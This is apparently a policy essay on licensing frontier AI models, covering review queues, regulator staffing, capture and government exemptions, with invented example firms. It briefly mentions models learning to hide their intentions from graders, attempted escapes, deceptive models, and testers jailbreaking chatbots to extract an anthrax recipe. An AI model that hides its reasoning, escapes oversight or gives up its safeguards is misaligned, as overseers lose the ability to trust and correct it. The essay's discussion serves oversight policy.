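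OpenAI's proposed guidelines for training frontier models safely cover how a developer checks its training data, isolates the model, monitors it and investigates incidents. Automated graders should not see a model's chain of thought, since rewarding it for reasoning that looks good could teach it to hide its intentions. Developers should also store records of what agents do in a form nobody can alter. Several senior managers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would review the safety case, and each could veto the training run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time.

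In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz thinks full adoption would put the industry far ahead of current practice, but he doubts that the items add up to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries, among other things, about the reliance on lists, which cover only the dangers someone has thought of. He would also count an attempt by a model to misbehave as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it or the model gave up. He is right about this, because a developer that records only successful escapes will learn about a dangerous tendency too late.

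The guidelines also fall short as a basis for licensing because they cover reinforcement learning but not deployment, and because every manager with a veto works for the developer. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured and "defensible" arguments. It is hard to know whether an argument is defensible until someone with no stake in the outcome has tried to refute it. Licensing would give officials that job and their own veto.

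Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed that companies prove their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported that they left open how anyone would enforce this and what part governments would play. They would set the levels largely by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower figures being better. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. Developers can measure perplexity during training, which would suit a licence with checkpoints. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that figures from different laboratories are hard to compare and don't reflect the gains from step-by-step reasoning. The figures OpenAI has published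 come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

### How the standard affects the pace

The same licensing procedure could delay Corvane by weeks or stop it altogether, depending on what the law asks it to show.

| What Corvane must show | Can it do so? | Effect on development |
|---|---|---|
| A trial with about 3,500 novices rules out an effect above 2 points | Probably, if the model has little effect | A delay while it recruits people and runs the trial |
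| The model will never deceive anyone | No known method | A moratorium until researchers find one |
| It has written a report on ten listed topics | Yes | A few weeks of writing, perhaps during other work |

OpenAI's experience suggests that developers need time to meet even the standards they set for themselves. The company acknowledges that its new safety cases and its demand for stronger evidence during training slow its releases. Help Net Security reported in August that tighter security had caused significant costs and delays to frontier research, and that monitoring added an estimated 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. If Corvane spent half its computing power on work that needed such monitoring and could not buy more, it would get about 9 per cent less done. The loss would continue after Corvane obtained its licence.

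A standard that no developer can yet meet would act as a moratorium, but a developer could end it for itself by finding the missing evidence. This would give companies a strong reason to pay for safety research, and also to lobby for a weaker standard, particularly if the research went slowly. OpenAI has said the industry has not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". A law that required reliable evidence of trustworthy behaviour would therefore probably halt the most capable models for now, and Congress should decide openly whether it wants that.

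The opposite danger is that a developer writes a long report, officials check only that every heading is present, and the model comes out on the planned date. The authority could make this less likely by requiring Corvane to name, before each important test, the result that would make it hold the model back. If Corvane can't name one, the test probably won't affect the decision and doesn't belong in the safety case.

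## Regulator staff and testing capacity

Officials have to read Corvane's safety case, repeat some of its tests and decide whether the evidence is good enough. The authority's review capacity is the number of applications its officials can assess properly in a year. If the law bars release until officials agree, this capacity limits how many models companies can release, whatever timetable Congress sets. For example, if Congress required decisions within 30 days, an authority able to complete five proper reviews a year could not meet that deadline for ten applicants.

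### What a review uses up

Specialists are the hardest resource for a licensing authority to obtain. Someone who can judge whether a model could hack into a power station usually can't judge whether it could help grow a virus, so the authority needs several small teams, and the most overstretched one determines how long reviews take. If only two officials can assess biological risks, hiring ten more hacking experts won't shorten the wait for a model that needs both reviews.

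The specialists also need unusual access. Developers often weaken or remove the safeguards on models they give the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* from NIST, the standards institute that houses the centre. The centre's agreements with developers also allow tests in classified settings, where staff need security clearances that can take new recruits months to get.

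Tests require computing power and people to interpret the results. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes testers at the UK's AI Security Institute who sent a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it gave them a recipe for anthrax. Agents take longer to assess because they work through many steps. Sayash Kapoor, who studies AI evaluation, explained in Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) that when an agent books a flight, for example, testers who check only the final booking can miss a huge mistake made along the way.

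Better safeguards make testing slower, so the same team can test fewer models in a year. The time British testers needed to find a general-purpose jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

Apollo Research's part in the outside assessment of OpenAI involves six people for four months, or two person-years of work. Ten reviews of that size a year would occupy 20 people full-time. That figure covers only work like Apollo's part, and three other organisations are also assessing OpenAI.

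### An illustrative queue

Nobody has run a licensing authority for frontier models, so the figures here are invented. Suppose an authority receives ten applications a year at random times, deals with them in order, and takes a randomly varying time over each. The average time from filing to decision, in years, is

1/(capacity − applications),

where both are numbers per year.

| Reviews the authority can complete in a year | Average length of a review | Average time from filing to decision |
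|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3.5 weeks | 10 weeks |
| 12 | 4.3 weeks | 6 months |
| 11 | 4.7 weeks | 1 year |
| 10 or fewer | 5.2 weeks or more | Keeps growing |

At a capacity of 11 reviews a year, the authority can handle every application it gets, yet the average applicant waits a year for a review that takes less than five weeks. Applications sometimes arrive close together, and one difficult review delays all those behind it. Reviewers can't make up for these delays during quiet weeks, when there is nothing to review.

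Small changes in staffing can therefore have a large effect on the average time. If a capacity of 12 takes 24 specialists and two of them leave, capacity falls to 11 and the average time doubles to a year. Making reviews more uniform in length would shorten it. If every review took exactly the same time, the average at a capacity of 11 would be about six and a half months.

These waits are long-run averages, and an authority that opened with no backlog would take years to reach the longer ones. The formula also assumes that developers keep filing at the same rate however long they wait. That assumption is reasonable for a release licence, because a developer can train its next model while the last one is in the queue.

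If developers can't start their next model until they have a decision on the last one, a longer queue means fewer applications. Five developers that each need six months to produce a model would file ten applications a year if decisions were instant. If the authority could complete 11 reviews a year, they would wait about nine weeks on average for a decision and produce models at 74 per cent of that rate. If it could complete only five, that limit would act as a quota, holding the five developers to at most half as many releases as with instant decisions.

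### The bodies that test models now

The United States, Britain and the European Union all have public bodies that assess frontier models, but developers do not need their approval to release a model. Staff shortages have therefore reduced testing rather than delayed releases.

| Body | Staff | Money | Testing so far | Evidence on speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US centre | Probably about 30 | $10 million a year, plus a loan | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 | Unclear |
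| UK AI Security Institute | Roughly 100 | About £66 million a year, with £120 million more announced | 22 models in one set of attacks | Findings on one model six days after its announcement |
| EU AI Office | 145, including 38 in AI safety | Unclear | No published evaluation under its new powers | First information requests within a month of gaining those powers |

The US centre changed its name this autumn to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts its funding for the year at about $15 million, including half of a two-year government loan. Transformer also reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff, which suggests that the US centre has about 30.

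The centre carried out more than 40 evaluations in the two and a half years after its creation, or about 16 a year. That rate doesn't show that it could handle the ten applications in the illustration, because NIST's total includes evaluations of models already on sale, and a test of a single skill may count as one evaluation. A licensing review would have to cover every serious danger and end in a decision that officials could defend.

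The British institute has the most money. Mint's *AI oversight* gives its annual budget, and The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported an extra £120 million in October. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* describes 1.8 million attempts to break the safeguards of 22 models, which the institute did not name. These figures do not cover all the models it has tested.

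British testers can work quickly. The Indian Express reported that they published findings on Anthropic's Mythos six days after the company announced it, and that they got past the safeguards on a new version of ChatGPT in about six hours. But the testers may have had Mythos before the announcement, and finding one way past a safeguard is much quicker than showing that there are no others.

A well-funded tester can also lack access to the models it needs to test. In September the institute wrote that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* also mentioned earlier reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until after an American review. Britain has since announced that it is testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. An American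 licensing authority could avoid this problem if the law made access a condition of the licence.

The European figures depend on which staff are counted. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) cites a European Commission official for the total of 145, which includes 34 people in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the 2027 budget. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* estimates that about 35 people oversee the most powerful models and that the work will probably require more than 150.

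The AI Office can demand access to models, but it began by asking for documents. Some of its first requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mondaq says the office can evaluate a model itself if the information it gathers is insufficient. Starting with documents is sensible for a small staff, but it leaves the testing largely to the developers.

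### Why the posts are hard to fill

Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told a House hearing in July that experts in testing AI could easily earn more in the private sector. He suggested short "tours of duty" in government, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. CAISI has also invited guest researchers and non-profit organisations to work with it. Short stays bring in recent knowledge, but each departure reduces testing capacity until a successor learns the work. Officials who expect to return to industry create a risk of regulatory capture. European pay scales make it hard to recruit such experts too, according to Dagens PS.

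The US centre's appropriation has stayed at $10 million for three fiscal years. A House bill would raise it to $20 million, though the bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, told the hearing that the centre would probably need close to $100 million. If the centre has 30 staff, its present $15 million comes to only about $500,000 per person, which has to cover computing power and secure facilities as well as salaries.

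More money would not solve all of the centre's staffing problems. The White House removed one director in April after four days in the post, his successor resigned within months, and the centre still had no permanent head in November. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported that officials told the centre in June to stop publishing its assessments, which gives researchers who want to publish a reason to work elsewhere. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported that the administration also planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House.

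New money would also take time to have an effect. Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, argues in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that the government can't build the expertise for complex regulation in days or even months. If a licensing law took effect at once, the queue might be longest in the first year, when every developer would be applying and the authority would still be hiring.

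### Fees, deadlines and AI reviewers

User fees cut the median wait for drug approval by almost half in their first years. An AI licensing authority would have far fewer applicants to share the cost. If ten applications a year had to raise the $100 million Obernolte has in mind, the fee for each would be $10 million, about a tenth of the cost of training a leading model in 2024. A large developer could easily pay that, but an authority that relied on ten applicants for its fees might be reluctant to offend any of them. The fees would also add little capacity if government pay scales still applied.

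A deadline adds no reviewers, so its effect depends on what happens when it passes. Suppose the authority that can complete 11 reviews a year has 60 days for each application, and any model still undecided may then go on sale. Its reviewers drop that application and turn to the next, which clears the queue but leaves some reviews unfinished. On the same assumptions as before, about a third of models would come out without a finished review, or nearly two-thirds if capacity fell to five reviews a year. If the developer must instead keep waiting after the deadline, no unreviewed model gets through, but the authority can easily miss the deadline.

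AI could increase capacity by writing tests and reading the records of what agents did. If those jobs take half of each review and AI cuts the time they need by four-fifths, capacity would rise from 11 to about 18 reviews a year, and the average time to a decision would fall from a year to about six weeks. If AI also helped developers produce more models, so that 17 applications arrived each year, the average would rise to nine months. AI would not shorten a laboratory trial with human volunteers. Officials would also need evidence that the reviewing model reported faults reliably, especially if the applicant had built it.

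### Private evaluators and the Boeing 737 MAX

The authority could also leave testing to private evaluators and make the licensing decisions itself. A draft House bill, the Great American AI Act, would have the US centre license auditors and write rules on their conflicts of interest. Bullock thinks this could work much better than Illinois's audit law, under which developers choose and pay their own auditors and no regulator can write detailed rules. He expects auditors in Illinois to compete for customers by causing them the least trouble. He also notes that the draft bill may not require developers to act on their auditors' findings.

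The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to check every part of every new aircraft, so it authorises units inside manufacturers to do some of the checking. Members of these units act for the FAA when they confirm that a design meets the rules, but the manufacturer pays them. While Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, its unit had about 1,500 members, and the FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 staff.

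Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a false reading from one sensor led new flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of American and foreign aviation experts, found in 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about this software to assess it independently. The panel also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. It recommended that the agency employ enough experienced engineers that it would not have to delegate decisions for lack of staff.

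The House transportation committee's report of September 2020 was harsher. It concluded that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA, and that some Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the agency had known of problems and not passed them on. The committee cited an internal Boeing survey from 2016 in which 39 per cent of employees in that role reported potential undue pressure. Congress responded in December 2020 with a law that gave the FAA more control over who serves in these units.

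Delegation had saved the FAA a great deal of work, but the United States then grounded the aircraft for 20 months. Still, flying in America remained very safe. *Certified Safe* counts two deaths since 2010, leaving out the 346 people killed in the two crashes because both flights belonged to foreign airlines, but the record is strong even with them included. The inquiries are better evidence against delegating the parts of a design that officials don't yet understand than against all delegation.

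Officials understand few parts of an AI model well, which would severely limit the work they could safely delegate to private evaluators. They could delegate checks that have a clear right answer, such as whether the developer stores its weights as promised. The authority should itself judge whether a model deceives its users until there is an agreed way to test for it. It could reduce the pressure on evaluators to please developers by choosing the evaluators itself and paying them from the developer's fee. But private evaluators recruit from the same small pool of experts as the government, so using them would add less capacity than one might expect from their number.

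### A deliberate shortage

A shortage of reviewers can arise without anyone planning it. Transformer reported that members of both parties on the House science committee favoured more money for the US centre, but that a procedural rule capped the amount at $20 million. Some people may also prefer a small testing body. Hindustan Times reported that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI and a venture capitalist, has warned that an overzealous testing process could slow deployment.

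Cutting the licensing authority's budget can speed up AI development if models may go ahead when officials don't answer, or slow it if models have to wait. Depending on the rule, people who want faster development or people who want slower development have a reason to keep the authority small. It is hard to prove that a staff shortage is deliberate, but an accident would be unlikely if Congress required reviews, refused to fund the staff to do them, and also refused developers' offers to pay for more staff.

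If Congress wants fewer frontier models, it could set a yearly limit on approvals and still pay for enough reviewers to spend months on each one. That would be more honest than slowing development through a queue, and the reviews would be better. A supporter of slower AI could defend the queue on the grounds that Congress has no duty to make AI development fast, and that taking applicants in order of arrival may be fairer than letting officials pick favourites. But a queue delays a harmless translation model for as long as a dangerous one. It also lets members of Congress slow an industry without voting to do so, so voters can't tell whom to credit or blame.

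A backlog is also an unreliable way to slow development, because officials with too many applications can shorten their reviews or let applicants do them. Political leaders and advisers may also decide without them. The Commerce Department's own testing centre had apparently examined one of Anthropic's models days before the department restricted them in June, but Transformer reports that the centre's findings had little influence on the decision. Before 1992, by contrast, the FDA's reviews stayed slow for years and the agency did not give up its standard of proof. But the FDA had a long-established reputation to protect, which a new AI authority would lack, and frontier developers are few, rich and able to complain loudly. An overloaded AI authority would therefore probably slow development at first and then start approving models with little scrutiny. Congress could watch for this by requiring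 the authority to publish the waiting time and the hours spent on each review. If both fell while the staff stayed the same size, officials would probably be examining the models less carefully.

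## Capture of the licensing body by established companies

An authority with plenty of reviewers could still end up serving the interests of the companies it regulates, which economists call regulatory capture. They usually trace the idea to George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries generally obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

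Stigler argued that an industry may ask the government for rules rather than money because a subsidy attracts new firms, which take a share of it, whereas control over entry keeps the benefit with existing firms. Licences were among his main examples. The Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. The number of licensed interstate trucking companies had fallen steadily, even though the freight they carried had grown greatly and more than 5,000 applications for new licences arrived each year.

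These examples are a warning about licences that can be refused for reasons other than safety. The airline board could turn away a safe airline because it thought the public did not need another one. Congress could avoid this in an AI law by making safety the only ground for refusal.

An essay on ProMarket, written fifty years after Stigler's article, argues that he overclaimed. Sam Peltzman, whose study of drug approval appeared two years after the article, takes a milder view than Stigler. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he thinks rules can improve health or safety on balance and still weaken competition. Large drug companies can more easily bear the cost of proving that a drug works than small companies can, and many small American banks disappeared after the financial reforms of 2010.

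### What would count as evidence

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture as policy that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. Suppose an established company tells the licensing authority that one of the authority's tests is faulty, and independent scientists agree. If the authority then corrects the test, the company has influenced policy, but not against the public interest, so this isn't capture. Requiring a $30 million laboratory trial that a newcomer can't afford would suit the established company, but it isn't capture either if no cheaper method detects a serious danger. It would be capture if the company persuaded the authority to require monitoring software that only the company sells, even though cheaper software worked just as well.

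These cases are hard to tell apart in practice. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has argued that a match between a rule and one group's wishes does not prove capture, as Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) note in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. Some of Stigler's own evidence is a match of this kind. He found that in the early 1930s states allowed heavier four-wheel trucks where farms had more trucks, where roads were better, and where railways carried freight over longer distances and so competed less with trucks. The pattern fits his theory, but it doesn't show whether farmers or railways influenced the limits. His example from Texas and Louisiana is more direct evidence. Both states limited a truck to 7,000 pounds of cargo if it served two or more railway stations, and to 14,000 if it served only one. It is hard to think of a reason for that difference except to protect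 the railways.

The best evidence of whether an AI licensing authority had been captured would be a record of what its specialists recommended, what a company asked for and what the authority then did. It would be reasonable to conclude that the authority had been captured if it repeatedly overruled its specialists in the company's favour without giving a technical reason, or if it repeatedly approved one company's models on the same kind of evidence it had rejected from another.

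An Illinois bill of 2026 required large AI developers to hire outside auditors. Shaw Local reported that Anthropic, a safety group, a state agency and Senate Republicans contributed to amendments. The changes postponed the deadline from 2027 to 2028 and made clear that the bill created no civil liability, which developers would probably welcome, but they also added disclosure duties and fees. Shaw Local did not report who requested each change, so it is unclear from its account whether Anthropic weakened the bill.

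### How a company could gain control

Fixed costs are the simplest way for a licence to protect established companies. If a licence costs $30 million in trials, lawyers and fees, it adds 1 per cent to the budget of a company that spends $3 billion a year and 20 per cent to the budget of one that spends $150 million. Delay also hurts newcomers more, because an established developer can sell its previous model while officials review the next one.

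An authority may also depend on companies for information. Under *Certified Safe* and most other licensing proposals, developers would supply most of the evidence. A developer can omit an awkward result or keep the discussion on technical details that it understands better than anyone else. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that lawmakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to the large technology companies for expertise, although those companies have a stake in the answer.

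Tran and colleagues looked for signs of capture in 2,664 public comments sent to federal agencies about 40 proposed rules or requests for information on AI. In comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and legal sources. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that companies gain control through public comments alone. This is evidence against one method of capture, but the study did not cover confidential test results or private meetings, from which a licensing authority would learn more.

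Staff can move between the authority and the companies. An official who hopes to work for Corvane may avoid offending it, even if nobody there has offered a job. One of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed expected companies to compete to hire whoever wrote the first AI rules. That competition could also give officials a reason to write complicated rules that only an insider can explain. A ban on taking such jobs for several years would reduce both temptations, but it would also make it harder to recruit from the small group of people who can test frontier models.

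Companies can also write the standards themselves. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted the industry to develop its own standards, which a government body could then adopt, according to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025). Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that standards go to NIST to be adopted but are not necessarily created there. Officials should listen to companies because they know what is technically possible, but established companies could turn their existing practices into law. They would then have nothing to change, newcomers would have to copy them, and the public would gain little safety. Officials could check for this by asking what the companies that wrote a proposed standard would have to change to meet it.

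### What experts told Wei and colleagues

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. They did not approach anyone who then worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. They asked each expert what AI regulation should achieve, then showed them a list of ways companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most.

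| Method of influence | Interviews that raised it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, for example by deciding which risks people discuss | 15 |
| Lobbying and other direct advocacy | 13 |
| Influence over academics | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| The status of technical experts and executives | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Most of the experts worried that companies would obtain weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two of those doubted this was happening. One of them said regulatory barriers to entry did not apply to "billion-dollar training runs", since few newcomers could pay for one anyway. Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy.

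These results reflect what informed outsiders believed in early 2024, and Wei and colleagues warn against treating them as predictions. The sample was small and not random. The experts gave 14 different goals for AI regulation, so they would probably disagree about which policies counted as capture. No authority was yet enforcing rules for general-purpose AI in the United States, Britain or the European Union, which may explain why few experts discussed biased enforcement. A licensing authority would give companies a much stronger reason to seek favourable decisions.

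A later study by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, is more pessimistic. It mapped how the industry influences policy, and its abstract reports 249 instances of capture mechanisms. The most frequent justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest is at stake. These are arguments for less regulation, which fits what the experts told Wei and colleagues. But a count of mechanisms alone can't show how often companies made a policy worse.

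### What the companies have asked for

If licences protect established companies, those companies should support them, and the May 2023 Senate testimony of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, seemed to fit. He said he would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away, according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*. OpenAI had released GPT-4 two months earlier, and Altman wrote in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023) that the company had first spent more than six months evaluating, testing and improving it. A licence that required similar work might therefore have changed little for OpenAI while slowing its rivals.

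Two years later Altman took the opposite position. Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful a "heavy-handed prior approval" process would be to the race with China, and Altman replied that it would be "disastrous". Smith agreed that such requirements would slow innovation. Cruz's question was leading, and Altman also said that self-regulation was not enough. But he did not defend the agency he had proposed. He explained that he had learned more about how the world works and become more afraid of regulation going too far.

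Stigler's theory does not easily explain this change. OpenAI had more than 500 million weekly users by then, so it had more to protect from newcomers than in 2023. Altman may have worried more about Chinese rivals that would not need an American licence, adapted to a Senate that had become hostile to regulation, or simply changed his mind.

OpenAI's position had shifted again by September 2026. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reported that Altman called the government's voluntary review of the Astra model a "productive process". A week later, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters. This was not necessarily a return to supporting licensing, because rules can be mandatory without requiring approval, and OpenAI's June blueprint did not require it.

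Anthropic has also supported regulation without asking for a licensing agency. Like OpenAI, it testified for the Illinois bill, and its draft federal bill would require the government to persuade a judge before stopping a model. Meta has a stronger reason to oppose licensing, since it publishes the weights of some of its models and officials would probably demand more evidence before allowing their release. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called on the United States to lower barriers to open models in August 2026, Hindustan Times reported.

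Start-ups have complained mainly about cost. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups and small AI companies, called the Illinois audits an "expensive requirement" for companies with few or no lawyers. The bill covered only large developers with revenue above $500 million, so it would have spared most such companies. Kudon replied that $500 million would not seem like much as the industry grew. This objection is weak because a start-up with revenue of $50 million that doubled every year would take more than three years to reach the threshold, and could afford an auditor by then.

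Wei and colleagues note that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private, so a company's public position is poor evidence of what it wants. The changes it requests to a bill's text would be more revealing, particularly if lawmakers had to publish those requests.

### Would licences shut out competitors?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued against licensing in 2023, partly because it would concentrate AI development in a few companies. If thousands of products depended on the same few models, a flaw in one model could affect them all. Advocates of open models add that a small group giving its model away has no sales revenue to pay for a license application.

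Some of the people who make this argument have interests of their own. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of companies whose accusations of capture seem self-serving, and cite statements by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the head of Hugging Face, among others. Such interests are a reason to check the claims carefully, but the claims could still be correct.

President Trump raised a different objection on 14 September, after several AI leaders had called for slower development. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever wanted regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", WLRN reported in *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* The argument about capture assumes almost the reverse, that established companies expect regulation to make them richer. The AI leaders may have expected any rules to be mild, or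 to hurt their rivals more. They may also have been sincerely worried and willing to accept lower profits.

A licence would probably do little to keep newcomers out of the most expensive part of the industry, because training costs already do that. The objection is stronger for companies just large enough to need a licence. A size threshold can exempt them, though it would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model. Stigler's article suggests that legislators may be quite willing to help small firms. When the government rationed oil imports in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of the oil they processed, and the largest received 3.8 per cent.

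Public money could lower the barrier without exempting any company. The authority could pay for the $30 million trial when Ostrin applies and charge Corvane the full price. Public funding would also make the authority less dependent on fees, and could pay for scientists who could design a standard without a developer's help. The authority would need such scientists if it set the safety standards itself, as Americans for Responsible Innovation and others urged in September.

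Independent evaluators would give officials a second source of evidence. If the authority chose and paid them, they would avoid the pressure that Boeing's own certifiers faced, but they could still grow sympathetic to developers they meet at conferences.

Published decisions would help rivals and researchers find unequal treatment. If the authority explained why it approved Corvane's model and refused Ostrin's, Ostrin could point out that its evidence was just as good. Officials would have to leave out trade secrets and dangerous technical details, and companies would press them to leave out more. Most of the experts interviewed doubted that transparency alone would restrain the industry. Transparency would work better if an outside reviewer could see the full file and check that the published reasons were the real ones.

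### Capture in a market of three companies

Capture could slow AI development by reducing competition or speed it up by making approval automatic. Suppose six developers each need 180 days to produce a model, and they release their models at unrelated times. One of them, Corvane, could spend another 60 days on safety tests. It expects the tests to save $250 million by preventing faults, but it will lose customers worth $400 million if a rival releases a model during those 60 days.

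With five rivals, the chance that at least one releases a model during those 60 days is about 87 per cent. Corvane's expected loss is $347 million, so it skips the tests. If the cost of licensing drives out three developers, only Corvane, Ostrin and a third company, Halvex, remain. With two rivals, the chance falls to 56 per cent and Corvane's expected loss to $222 million, so it runs the tests. If the other two face the same choice, they run them as well.

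But having fewer competitors doesn't guarantee less racing, because the companies that survive may also have more to lose. If Corvane's share of the market doubled, so that a rival's release cost it $800 million, the expected loss would be $444 million and Corvane would skip the tests after all. Higher profits could also pay for more computing power, which would speed up training.

The authority's behaviour matters too. Suppose an independent authority takes 45 days over each review and sends back one model in three for 90 days of repairs, an average delay of 75 days. A captured authority approves everything in five days. If no developer can start its next model until it has released the last one, each developer's models come out this many days apart:

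| Authority | Six companies | Three companies that run the extra tests | Three companies that skip them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 255 | 315 | 255 |
| Captured | 185 | 245 | 185 |

If the established companies shut out their rivals and also obtain automatic approval, the interval could be 245 days, close to the 255 days of the uncaptured market. But the companies would choose their own tests, and nobody independent would check the results. If they raced anyway, the interval would fall to 185 days, and the licence would hardly slow them.

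The experts' fear of weak rules suggests that automatic approval is the greater danger, though it is only modest evidence about a licensing authority that doesn't exist yet. Still, a company that had spent billions on a model would have an immediate reason to want quick approval, but might wait years to benefit from keeping out a newcomer.

Other industries might also try to capture the authority. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that AI threatens the income of lawyers, teachers, doctors and media companies. They could press a central regulator for strict rules, as the railways did against trucks. Their influence would slow AI, but perhaps in the wrong places. For example, a lawyers' association has a strong reason to oppose cheap legal advice from AI, but little reason to care how a developer secures a training run.

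If a licence left only a few companies developing frontier AI, they would find it easier to agree on what to ask of the licensing authority and would have more money to spend on persuading it. Having used their influence to keep rivals out, they could later use it to shorten their own reviews. People who want slower AI development might overlook this risk and accept such a licence because they expect fewer companies to be easier to supervise.

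## Government AI projects exempt from licensing

A licensing authority that resists pressure from AI companies may still have no power over models the government builds for itself. Laws that require licenses for dangerous technology often exempt the military and its suppliers. Private companies do much of the government's technical work, so an exemption meant for the government can also cover them.

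### Four ways to get a model

The Defense Department could get a frontier model in at least four ways. Its own staff could train one, or it could pay Corvane to train one. It could take a model that Corvane already sells and have it retrained for secret work, perhaps so that it no longer refuses to write attack software. Or it could buy the service that Corvane's other customers use.

Buying a model from Corvane raises the fewest problems, because Corvane would have needed a licence to sell it to the public anyway. A retrained model is harder to deal with, because if Corvane's safety case relied on the model refusing dangerous requests, the case no longer applies once somebody has removed the refusals.

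Companies already adapt models for classified work. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for American national security agencies that refuse less often when handling classified material. The next month the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which President Trump ordered in November 2025, is meant to train scientific models on federal data, but those need not be frontier models. None of this shows that any agency has trained a frontier model itself, though one could have done so in secret.

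### Reactors outside civilian licensing

The NRC, the civilian nuclear regulator, does not license every reactor, because the Atomic Energy Act has exempted government projects since 1954. The U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* exempts anyone building or running a facility "under contract with and for the account of the Commission" from needing a licence. The Commission was then the Atomic Energy Commission, which made weapons material and regulated the industry. The Energy Department later took over the weapons plants and kept their exemption. The Defense Department can also acquire a reactor for military purposes without a licence, and its contractors can use that reactor.

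The words "for the account of" limit the exemption to work done for the government. For radioactive materials, a federal regulation reproduced by CustomsMobile is more specific. It exempts the Energy Department's main contractors for work at sites the government owns or controls, for nuclear weapons research, and for reactors in government vehicles and ships. Other contractors can be exempt only if the NRC finds adequate assurance that the work poses no undue risk to the public.

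Congress has sometimes required one part of the government to get a licence from another. A 1974 law requires the NRC to license certain Energy Department facilities, including demonstration reactors meant to show that a design is suitable for commercial use. An AI law could make the same distinction by requiring a licence for a government model that was a trial version of a commercial product.

Recent policy has moved the other way. In May 2025 President Trump told the Energy Department to authorise test reactors outside its national laboratories, aiming for three to achieve a self-sustaining chain reaction by 4 July 2026. The department chose 11 projects that August, and the companies pay their own costs. The order that set the NRC's 18-month limit also required the agency to create a faster route for designs that the Energy or Defense Department had tested, without reopening risks those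 departments had already dealt with. A company can therefore start on the exempt route and reach the NRC with part of the review already done. Corvane would want the same arrangement for a model first built under a defence contract.

The safety record of exempt reactors is mixed. The Navy reports that it has run reactors for decades without a reactor accident, but an Army reactor in Idaho exploded in January 1961 and killed its three operators. The Navy's record is good evidence that a project can be safe without an outside licence, though weaker evidence about AI. The Navy has long experience with a single type of reactor and trains everyone who operates one, whereas AI developers replace their models every few months.

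### The European exclusion

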